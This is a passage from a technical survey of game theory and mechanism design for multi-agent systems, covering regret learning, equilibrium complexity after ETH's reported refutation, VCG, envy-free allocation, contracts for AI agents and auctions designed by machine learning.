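The utilities are known numbers, so these conditions are linear in $p$. Adding the requirements that the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1 gives a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The program can also maximise any linear objective, and maximising welfare gives the 10.5. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' choices are independent. Independence means that $p$ is a product of separate probabilities, which is not a linear condition, so finding a Nash equilibrium is much harder.

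A controller does not help in the traveller's dilemma. The argument about the highest claim also applies to recommended claims, so the only correlated equilibrium is again for both players to claim 2.

### Learning from regret

Agents can reach correlated outcomes without a controller, by learning from repeated play. An agent's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by always playing that action, given what the others did:

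$$R_i^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\big].$$

Under regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, the agent chooses its next action with probability proportional to its positive regrets:

$$p_i^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_i^T(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R_i^T(b),0)}.$$

If no regret is positive, the agent may choose any action. Suppose both robots yield at their first crossing and both press on at their second. Robot I has earned $6 + 0 = 6$. Always yielding would have earned it 8 and always pressing on would have earned it 7, so its regrets are 2 for yielding and 1 for pressing on. It therefore yields next time with probability 2/3.

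The rule works because the expected changes in the actions' regrets in the next round, each weighted by that action's current positive regret, add up to zero whatever the other agents do. Positive regrets can therefore grow only through random variation in individual rounds, and the expected average regret per round after $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A_i|/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. At the crossing, this bound is about 0.1 after 10,000 rounds.

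If all agents have low average regret, the distribution of their joint actions over time is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its recommended action. This follows directly from the definition of regret, but it describes only average play, and the agents' actual choices may keep cycling. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average strategy also approaches a minimax strategy. Counterfactual regret minimization extends regret minimization to game trees such as poker's.

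To reach a full correlated equilibrium, each agent has to track its regret in finer detail. For each pair of actions $a$ and $b$, it records how much more it would have earned by playing $b$ every time it played $a$. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that when agents choose actions by a rule based on these regrets, their average joint play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

The difference matters for Conitzer's further claim that if both agents use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that considers only the agent's own utility, they will end up at the bad equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, the finer records do force average play towards both travellers claiming 2, but low ordinary regret does not. Suppose both travellers always make the same claim as each other, which is 96, 97, 98, 99 or 100 equally often. They average 98, while the best fixed claim would have earned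 97.6 against the same opponent. Neither has any ordinary regret, although a traveller who knew that the other's next claim was 100 would undercut it. Conitzer's prediction may well hold for particular algorithms, but a guarantee of low regret is not enough to establish it.

### Commitment

All these agents choose without knowing what the others have chosen. An agent that can bind itself in advance, for instance by publishing its program, can sometimes do better. Consider this game:

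| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player earns more from U than from D in either column. The column player therefore expects U and picks L, so the only equilibrium gives the row player 1. If the row player first commits to D, the column player's best reply is R, and the row player gets 2. If the row player instead commits to an even mix of U and D, the column player expects 0.5 from either column. If the column player breaks this tie in the row player's favour, it picks R, and the row player expects $(3+2)/2 = 2.5$. The row player can guarantee almost as much without relying on the tie-break by committing to play D 51% of the time. The column player then strictly prefers R, and the row player expects 2.49.

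Economists call this a Stackelberg strategy, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 analysis of firms that move first. The row player gains by giving up the freedom to switch to U, which it would want to do once the column player had chosen R. The follower must therefore believe the commitment, and must know the leader's probabilities but not the action drawn. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, a leader who can commit to a mix never does worse than in its best Nash equilibrium, since it could commit to its strategy from that equilibrium. To find the best commitment, the leader solves one linear program for each of the follower's actions, finding the mix that gives the leader the highest payoff while making that action a best reply, and then chooses the best of these mixes. Security agencies have used such calculations to schedule patrols.

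### Games played over time

Robots that share a floor meet again and again, and their choices change the situation in which they next meet. Lloyd Shapley modelled this in 1953 with what researchers now call a Markov game. It is an MDP in which several agents act at once, each with its own reward function, and all of them see the state. With two players and opposed rewards, the Bellman equation needs only one change. In place of the maximum over one agent's actions, it takes the minimax value of the game that the two agents face in that state:

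$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,b}\Big[R(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,b,s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

When two agents have exactly opposed rewards, value iteration finds an equilibrium. With other rewards, an equilibrium in which actions depend only on the current state always exists, but each state may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so value iteration has no single value to use for that state. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that even approximating a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

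A repeated game is a Markov game with one state. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, again with payoffs of 3 each for mutual silence, 2 each for mutual confession and 4 for a lone confessor, and each player stays silent until the other confesses, then confesses in every later round. A player who confesses first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. With discount factor $\gamma$, staying silent is at least as good as confessing when $3 \ge 4(1-\gamma) + 2\gamma$, which means $\gamma \ge 1/2$. This fails if both players know which round is last, because they have no reason to stay silent in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

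The folk theorem, so named because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, generalises this. Any average payoffs that the players could produce together can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players are patient enough and each gets more than the others could hold it to by acting together against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 2. One equilibrium therefore has both stay silent forever. In another, player I confesses every fifth round and player II stays silent throughout, so player I averages 3.2 and player II 2.4. Player II accepts this because refusing would lead to endless confession and a payoff of 2.

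Repetition makes cooperation possible but also makes prediction harder, because the theorem permits the fair arrangement, the lopsided one, its mirror image and permanent confession. Which one the agents reach depends on something outside the payoffs, such as a convention, past play or a conversation beforehand. If two agents learn separately, each may learn its part of a different equilibrium, and the combination need not be an equilibrium.

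### What it takes to find an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium can be easy or apparently very hard, depending on its type:

| What to find | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Minimax strategies, two-player zero-sum game | Polynomial |
| Correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare | Polynomial in the size of the payoff table |
| Best commitment, two players | Polynomial |
| Equilibrium of a repeated game, two patient players | Polynomial |
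| Any Nash equilibrium, two players | PPAD-complete |
| Whether some Nash equilibrium reaches a given welfare | NP-complete |

Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, so the usual proofs of NP-hardness do not apply to them. The standard example, EndOfALine, involves an enormous network in which every point has at most one predecessor and one successor, and two small circuits compute both. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of a line or another start. Such a point must exist, but the line may be exponentially long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games follows such a line to an equilibrium, and takes exponential time in the worst case. Nobody has proved that every method of finding an equilibrium must be slow, but a fast one could be used to solve every other problem in PPAD quickly.

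An approximate equilibrium may be enough. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own strategy. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that a small sample of actions from each player's strategy is enough to approximate any equilibrium. With $N$ actions per player, the sample needs about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ draws, and trying every such sample takes time $N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}$. This running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For a thousand actions, leaving out the constants, $N^{\log_2 N}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^N$ is about $10^{301}$.

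Polynomial-time methods give much rougher answers. The best guarantee for two players was 1/3 until *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.31. A player could still gain almost a third of the payoff range by switching strategies. As the number of players grows, the known guarantees approach 1, a bound that guarantees nothing. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason. If no polynomial-time method can find a close approximation for two players, then for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method can get within $\varepsilon$.

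For some games with many players, we know the exact error at which finding an approximate equilibrium stops being hard. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of several others, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. *PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with two actions per player, finding strategies in which every action a player uses earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply is PPAD-complete for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/3 and takes polynomial time at 1/3.

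### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some of the evidence that approximation is hard relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each on up to three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm that takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation without human input.

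The lower bounds for finding an approximate equilibrium with good welfare lose their support. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) derived a quasi-polynomial lower bound for this problem from ETH. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) extended it to every $\varepsilon$ below 1/8 and to related questions, such as whether any approximate equilibrium gives both players at least a certain payoff.

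Both proofs turn a 3-SAT formula into a game with roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions. Each player answers questions about a random block of about $\sqrt n$ parts of the formula. By the birthday paradox, two blocks of that size are likely to overlap, so inconsistent answers reduce the players' payoffs. Since $N^{\log N} = 2^n$, a method that solved the game much faster than $N^{\log N}$ would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows.

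With ETH false, that is no longer a contradiction. But in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Nobody has turned the new algorithm into a faster way to find good equilibria. Braverman and colleagues' reduction also remains valid, so a polynomial-time method for finding good equilibria would still give a $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt n)}$ algorithm for satisfiability (the tilde hides logarithmic factors), which would be far faster than the one OpenAI found.

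A weaker assumption, also unproved, gives a lower bound almost as strong as the old one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any constant $\delta > 0$. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it. Under this hypothesis, a theorem that Brunner and colleagues prove about such reductions rules out any method for the games above that takes time $N^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$, which includes every polynomial-time method. Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer give separate evidence of hardness by proving that finding good approximate equilibria is at least as hard as finding a small hidden cluster in a random network.

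OpenAI's algorithm does not undermine the best-known lower bound, which is for finding any approximate equilibrium at all. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant $\varepsilon$ this takes time $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$, nearly matching the sampling method. The proof assumes "ETH for PPAD", the hypothesis that EndOfALine takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ on circuits of size $n$. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a factor of any fixed power of $\log n$. OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of less than $\sqrt{\log n}$, which the assumption allows, as Deng and colleagues also observe.

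The tilde is essential because the new algorithm does speed up EndOfALine. An EndOfALine problem can be written as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to the size of the problem's circuits. If the hypothesis had required $2^{cn}$ time, the algorithm would have refuted it along with ETH.

*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the sampling method's dependence on $\varepsilon$ is close to the best possible. This result assumes ETH for PPAD and another conjecture, "PCP for PPAD", which OpenAI proved in September 2026. A second theorem in the paper, about games in which two cooperating players answer independent random questions, assumed ordinary ETH and can no longer rely on that assumption.

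PPAD-completeness and NP-completeness do not depend on ETH, and neither does Rubinstein's proof that with $n$ players, any method that learns about a game only by looking up payoffs needs exponentially many look-ups. The refutation also doesn't change what anyone can compute today. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

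### Should learning agents aim for equilibrium?

If equilibria are hard to find and there may be many of them, it is unclear whether a learning agent should look for one. Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager raised this issue in 2007 in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, when much research judged a learning algorithm by whether it converged to a Nash equilibrium, often without explaining what that achieved. They argued that researchers were pursuing several different aims. Someone who wants to compute an equilibrium or describe how people learn has reason to study convergence, but someone building one agent wants it to earn a high reward against the agents it will actually meet.

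In the crossing game, a robot that plays the mixed equilibrium yields two-thirds of the time, which is not the best response to a partner that always yields or one that always presses on. If the partner always yields, the robot averages 6.3 but would earn 7 by pressing on. If the partner always presses on, the robot averages 1.3 but would earn 2 by yielding.

In their replies, other researchers mostly accepted the call for clearer aims but drew different conclusions. Tuomas Sandholm thought direct algorithms often computed equilibria better than learning did, and that learning was most useful when the rules of the game were unknown. Peter Stone objected to the framing because he saw multi-agent learning in artificial intelligence as including many complex problems that game theory cannot usefully describe. Peyton Young surveyed which kinds of learning lead to Nash equilibrium and which lead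 only to something weaker. Hart and Mas-Colell had shown in 2003 that a broad class of simple adjustment rules, in which no agent takes account of the others' payoffs, fail to reach Nash equilibrium in some games.

Equilibrium can still be defended as a test of stability. If agents settle into anything else, at least one of them could do better by changing its own strategy, and a capable learner will eventually notice. In zero-sum games, the minimax strategy also guarantees an agent a minimum payoff against any opponent. In other games, low regret is easier to defend as a target than equilibrium, because an agent can achieve it on its own.

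But regret is calculated with the others' past actions held fixed, even when those actions were reactions to the agent's own. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who always confesses never has any regret, because confessing was the better reply to everything the other player did. Against a partner who stays silent until the player confesses and then always confesses, that player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, whereas staying silent would have earned 3 per round.

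## Theory: designing rules, payments and contracts

In the traveller's dilemma, the airline could stop the undercutting by dropping its bonus and penalty. Mechanism design is the study of such changes. The designer takes the agents and their preferences as fixed and chooses a mechanism, a set of rules that turns the agents' reports or bids into an outcome and, often, payments. The main obstacle is that only the agents know what they want, and they may lie about it.

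### The revelation principle

A designer could use sealed bids, rising prices, rounds of haggling or many other procedures. The revelation principle, which several economists proved in different versions in the 1970s, makes it unnecessary to examine them all. If some mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, then a mechanism in which each agent reports its preferences produces the same outcome in an equilibrium where every agent reports truthfully.

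The proof starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria. Each agent now reports its preferences to a program, which plays the old mechanism for the agent, using the strategy that an agent with those preferences would have used. If an agent could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained in the old mechanism by acting like an agent with the preferences it pretends to have. That would contradict the assumption that the old strategies were an equilibrium.

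If each agent's old strategy was best whatever the others did, truth-telling is best whatever the others report, which makes the new mechanism strategyproof. If the old strategy was best only on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others, truth-telling is best only when the others are truthful too.

The revelation principle is most useful for proving that something is impossible, because if no truthful mechanism can achieve a goal, no other mechanism can either. It is less useful as practical advice, because a full report of preferences may be enormous, agents may not trust the program running the mechanism with it, and the truthful version of a mechanism may have other, worse equilibria.

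### Charging agents for the loss they cause

Suppose three agents compete for two profitable delivery tasks, and each can take only one. Their values are:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 5 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG) picks the assignment $x^*$ with the highest total reported value. Here agent 1 gets A and agent 3 gets B, for a total of 15. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total:

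$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\ne i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j\ne i} v_j(x^*).$$

Without agent 1, the other two would take both tasks, worth 13 to them. With agent 1 present, they get 5, so agent 1 pays the difference, 8. Without agent 3, the best assignment gives A to agent 2 and B to agent 1, for a total of 14. With agent 3 present, the others get 10, so agent 3 pays 4. Agent 2 wins nothing and pays nothing. When the same rule is used to sell a single item, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

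To see why truth-telling is best, subtract the payment from agent $i$'s value:

$$v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j\ne i} v_j(x^*) - \max_x \sum_{j\ne i} v_j(x).$$

Agent $i$'s report has no effect on the last term. The other two terms add up to the total value of the assignment, with agent $i$ counted at its true value. VCG maximises the total reported value, so if agent $i$ reports truthfully, VCG maximises the same total that agent $i$ wants to maximise.

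Either agent can lose by lying. If agent 1 claims that A is worth only 8, it gets B for a payment of 5 and gains 1, instead of the 2 it would gain by telling the truth. Agent 2 can win A by claiming a value above 9, but it then pays 9 for a task worth 8 to it.

### What VCG cannot do

The argument covers only one agent lying alone. If agent 2 agrees to bid zero for both tasks, the assignment stays the same but the other two pay nothing. They save 12 between them and can share that saving with agent 2.

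Collusion can also change who wins. Suppose a large firm values two tasks at 10 as a pair and at nothing separately, while two small firms each want a different task and value it at 2. Under truthful bids, the large firm wins and pays 4. If each small firm instead bids 10, they win both tasks and pay nothing, because neither one's presence reduces what the others get. A single firm that wants both tasks can do the same by bidding under two names, which is easy when the bidders are programs.

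The payments also take money away from the group. In the first example, the agents pay 12 to someone outside it. If they instead shared the money equally, agent 2 could falsely claim that A was worth 8.9, which would raise the others' total payments to 13.8 and its own share from 4 to 4.6. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that when agents may have any values, no strategyproof mechanism always picks the best outcome and also keeps all the money among the agents.

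Computation is a further limit. Finding the best assignment takes polynomial time when each agent takes one task, but it is NP-hard when agents have separate values for combinations of tasks. With 30 tasks, there are more than a billion combinations. Fast approximation generally doesn't preserve truthfulness, because the proof depends on finding the exact maximum. Choosing a smaller set of assignments in advance and searching it exactly keeps truth-telling optimal, but the set may leave out the best assignments.

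VCG sometimes pays out more than it takes in. If a seller values an item at 4 and a buyer values it at 10, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 10. Someone else must supply the other 6, which equals the whole gain from the trade.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism avoids this problem when the buyer's and seller's values are private and independent, and their possible ranges overlap so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no mechanism can achieve all of the following in equilibrium: trade happens exactly when the buyer values the item more, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and nobody outside pays a subsidy. When both values come from the same range, this is because the mechanism must give each side an expected gain at least equal to the whole expected gain from trade to make truthful reports worthwhile.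 The two sides together would then have to receive at least twice what trade is expected to produce.

If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, perfect trading would produce an average gain of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the most any unsubsidised mechanism can achieve is 9/64, or 84% of this. One way to achieve it is for both sides to name a price and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least the asking price. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value 0.6 bids about 0.48 and a seller with value 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they miss a worthwhile trade. Agents that reason better would not remove this loss, because it comes from private information.

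### Allocation without money

Payments are not always possible or acceptable. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out nearly every strategyproof rule without payments if agents may have any preferences over the outcomes. But good rules exist when each agent cares only about what it receives.

Suppose each of four firms owns one time slot at a loading dock and would like a better one.

| Firm | Owns | Ranking of slots |
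|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slot 1 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 2 | Slot 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | Slot 3 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4 | Slot 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published the top trading cycles method in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. Each firm points to the owner of its favourite slot, and a firm that points to itself keeps its slot. Firms 1, 3 and 4 point to firm 2, and firm 2 points to firm 3. Firms 2 and 3 form a cycle, so they swap slots and leave. The others then point to the owner of their favourite remaining slot. Firms 1 and 4 point to each other, so they swap too. There is always at least one cycle, because the number of firms is finite and following the pointing from firm to firm must eventually lead back to a firm already visited.

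No firm ends up with a slot it likes less than the one it started with, and no group of firms could do better by trading only among themselves. The method is also strategyproof, meaning no firm can get a better slot by misreporting its preferences. For example, firm 4 wanted slot 2, but firms 2 and 3 were pointing at each other, and no report by firm 4 could have changed that.

If nobody owns the items initially, the group needs some standard of fairness. An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle to its own. This is impossible when two agents want the same single item, so researchers use weaker standards. Under envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), any envy would disappear if *some* item were removed from the envied bundle. Under envy-freeness up to any item (EFX), it would disappear whichever item was removed.

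*Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) illustrates the difference between EF1 and EFX with three items. Agent 1 values them at 2, 1 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 2, 0 and 1. If agent 1 gets the first two items and agent 2 gets the third, agent 2 envies agent 1. Removing the first item from agent 1's bundle would end the envy, but removing the second would not, so the allocation is EF1 but not EFX. The only EFX allocations give the first item to one agent and the remaining two to the other agent. One of those two items is worthless to the agent who holds it, but the agent with the first item values it.

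Allocations that are envy-free up to one item (EF1) always exist if extra items never make a bundle worse. One can be found by giving out the items one at a time, each to an agent whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some agents form a circle in which each envies the next, and giving each of them the bundle they envy makes them all better off. Repeating this eventually leaves someone unenvied. Because each new item goes to an unenvied agent, any envy it creates would disappear if that item were removed.

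Whether EFX allocations always exist was a central open question until 2026 and is still partly open. In the table, "additive" means that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values.

| Agents and values | EFX allocation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two agents, any values | Always exists |
| Any number of agents with identical values | Always exists |
| Three agents, additive values | Always exists |
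| Three agents, any values, up to seven items | Always exists |
| Three agents, any values, eight or more items | May not exist |
| Four or more agents, additive values | Open |
| Four or more agents, additive costs (chores) | May not exist |

Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) present the counterexample with eight items in *EFX Need Not Exist*. They first found a counterexample using a program for logical satisfiability problems, then built a version that people can check by hand. In their example, items overlap in what they provide, so an item can add less to a bundle that already covers the same needs. On 30 November 2026, Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues (2026) extended the positive results for three agents in *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation and Two Compatible*. They give two proofs, and found the first with the help of an AI. They show that an EFX allocation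 exists if two of the agents do not disagree in one extreme way. This disagreement occurs when there are two ways to split some items in half, and one agent prefers both halves of the first split to both halves of the second, while the other agent prefers the reverse.

The chores result, from *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026), is the most relevant one for dividing unwanted work among agents. For goods, leaving a few items unallocated makes EFX easier to achieve. With three agents, there is always an EFX allocation that leaves out at most one item.

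Mahabadi and colleagues found a case with four agents and eight items, all valuable to everyone, in which every EFX allocation is wasteful, meaning that another allocation would make some agent better off and none worse off. By contrast, when values are additive, maximising the product of the agents' utilities gives an allocation that is EF1 and not wasteful. All these guarantees concern the values that agents report, and an agent may be able to get a better bundle by lying.

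### Paying for hidden effort

Truthful reports do not help if the problem is what an agent does after it gets the job. Economists call this problem moral hazard. A principal pays an agent for work and sees the result, but cannot see how much effort the agent put in. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, a survey by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen in SIGecom Exchanges (2026), uses the following example.

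| Agent's choice | Agent's cost | Chance that the principal earns 0 | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The principal earns an average of 6 when the agent makes full effort and 4 when it makes some effort. If the principal could see effort, it would pay the agent 2 for full effort and keep 4. Because it can't, it must base payment on results, and payments can't be negative.

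Suppose the principal pays only when it earns 7. Moving from some effort to full effort raises the agent's chance of being paid by 1/3 and its cost by 1, so inducing full effort takes a payment of at least 3. At 3, the agent expects 0.5 from either effort level, and by standard assumption it then chooses the one the principal prefers. The principal expects $6 - \frac56 \times 3 = 3.5$, the most any contract can earn it. Paying for a result of 1 would weaken the incentive, because that result is three times as likely under some effort as under full effort.

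A linear contract gives the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of whatever the principal earns. The agent chooses full effort if $6\alpha - 2 \ge 4\alpha - 1$, so the share must be at least half. A share of exactly half leaves the principal with half of 6, or 3. A share of a quarter is enough for some effort and also leaves the principal with 3, which is three-quarters of 4.

With $n$ possible actions, a principal can earn up to $n$ times as much from the best contract as from the best linear one. But the best contract depends on exact probabilities that the principal rarely knows, and it may pay the agent less for a better result. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that if the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions, a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee.

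Linear contracts are also much easier to learn by trial and error, because a principal that sets the share slightly too high loses only a little. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ten possible results and a million rounds, the known bounds, ignoring constants, give an average regret per round of about 0.01 for linear contracts and at least about 0.3 for general ones.

Agents working in a team can free ride on each other's effort. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one agent works and 0.8 if two do, success is worth 1, and working costs each agent 0.09. A lone agent needs a share of $0.09/0.5 = 0.18$ to be willing to work. In a pair, each agent adds only 0.3 to the chance of success, so each needs a share of $0.09/0.3 = 0.3$. The principal keeps 0.41 on average with one agent and 0.32 with two, so it hires one, although hiring two would produce more total welfare.

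### Paying AI agents by result

Customers usually pay for AI agents by the token (a word or piece of a word) or by subscription. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) argues that charging by the token encourages long-windedness, while subscriptions encourage cheap, lower-quality work. Payment by result could give a provider a reason to use a better model even when the customer cannot see which model did the work.

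Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, calculate how large the agent's share would have to be. They assume that a model using $x$ tokens reaches accuracy $M(1-e^{-kx})$, where $M$ is its ceiling and $k$ is how fast it approaches it. If a token costs the agent $c$, measured relative to the value of the work, the agent uses no tokens when its share is below $\tau = c/(Mk)$, and otherwise uses

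$$x^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau}.$$

With only one model available, the principal does best by offering the agent a share of $\sqrt{\tau}$. If $\tau$ is 0.04, the principal should offer 20%, and the agent will stop at 80% of the model's ceiling. An agent that kept the full value of its work would reach 96%. Even the best linear contract therefore induces less effort than is efficient.

With two models, the agent switches to the better one once the agent's share passes a threshold. For Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters answering maths questions, the predicted threshold was 37%, and a simple learning algorithm switched at 41%. In another pairing, the better model was too expensive to be worth using at any share, and the algorithm always chose the cheaper one. These results support the calculation, but the algorithm was built to maximise its payment. *Incentive-Responsive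 Agents* (2026) points out that a contract has no effect unless the agent's policy can respond to it. A company that chooses which model answers a request can respond to money, but whether a language model does so in the middle of a task depends on its training.

Payment by result also requires someone to measure the result. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which a provider could answer with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The best contract paid $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. A stronger model checked short answers, and the contract paid $0.47 for those that passed. The customer did 14% better than under the best contract based only on length. This setup assumes that the provider's only hidden choice is which model to use, but a real provider could avoid every check by padding its answers. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general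 danger that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest.

### Auctions designed by machine learning

VCG maximises welfare, but a seller may prefer revenue. In 1981, Myerson found the revenue-maximising auction for a single item. For two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5, which raises the average revenue from 0.33 to 0.42. Nobody has a general formula for the revenue-maximising auction with several items and several bidders, even for two of each.

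Researchers therefore train neural networks to design auctions. RegretNet, an influential early system, uses one network to allocate the items and another to set the payments. The networks are trained to raise revenue on sampled bids, with a penalty based on the most any bidder could gain by lying about what the items are worth to them. This literature calls that maximum gain "regret", although it is measured within a single auction rather than over repeated play.

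The penalty works only if training finds the most profitable lie, which is hard to do. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such systems on auctions with three bidders and ten items. The measured gain from lying to RegretFormer was 0.005 under its own test settings and 0.144 under another system's settings, which searched in finer steps. With five bidders, a thorough search for profitable lies in another system took 217 hours. A low measured gain may therefore mean only that the search was weak. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that incentives can fail when real bids differ from the training data.

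GemNet removes the need for this search. It offers each bidder a menu of items and prices that depends only on the others' bids, and gives the bidder the entry that is best according to its own report. Lying cannot change the menu and can only lead to a worse choice from it, so the auction is strategyproof regardless of how well the training went. A final computation adjusts the prices so that two bidders never receive the same item.

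Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, train a network to calculate a ceiling on the revenue that any strategyproof auction can earn. The network's structure ensures that the ceiling is valid even if training is poor, though it will then be higher than necessary. With two items and uniformly distributed values, the ceiling is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue for two bidders and within 3.7% for three. RegretNet's reported revenue can exceed the ceiling only because its bidders can gain by lying.

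Language models can also search for rules written as computer programs. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a model proposes hospital policies in code, and a simulation scores them as providers adapt. People can read these rules more easily than a neural network, but the rules have been tested only on simulated providers.

### Auctions for a language model's words

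When several advertisers want to influence one generated text, there is no fixed list of items to sell. Paul Dütting, Vahab Mirrokni and colleagues proposed in 2024 to hold an auction for each token. Each advertiser makes a bid and has its own language model, which gives probabilities for the next token. One version averages these probabilities, weighted by the bids. Suppose an airline's model gives the airline's brand name a probability of 0.8 and a hotel's model gives the same name 0.2. If the airline bids 3 and the hotel bids 1, the name appears with probability $(3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2)/4 = 0.65$.

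Because a higher bid always moves the probabilities towards the bidder's own model, the system can use payments like those of a second-price auction. It first draws a random number, then works out the lowest bid at which the airline would still have got its word. If the draw means that the word appears whenever its probability is at least 0.5, that bid is 1, so the airline pays 1 instead of 3.

These payments give advertisers a reason to be honest only in their bids, so an advertiser could still supply a model that exaggerates its preferences. An advertiser that cares about the whole message may also value a word mainly for the sentences it leads to. Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken proposed in 2024 to auction complete replies instead. A model drafts many candidate replies, the advertisers report how much they value each, and payments make truthful reports their best choice.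 This accounts for preferences about the whole text, but the system has to generate and compare many replies to produce one.

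## Theory: voting and its limits

A mechanism can use payments to measure how much each agent wants something, but when the tenants of a warehouse have to agree on a shared traffic rule, they often have only their votes to decide by.

### The rule decides the winner

Suppose five firms vote on three traffic rules, A, B and C. Three firms rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner. Under the Borda rule, however, A gets $3 \times 2 = 6$ points and B gets $3 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 7$, so B wins.

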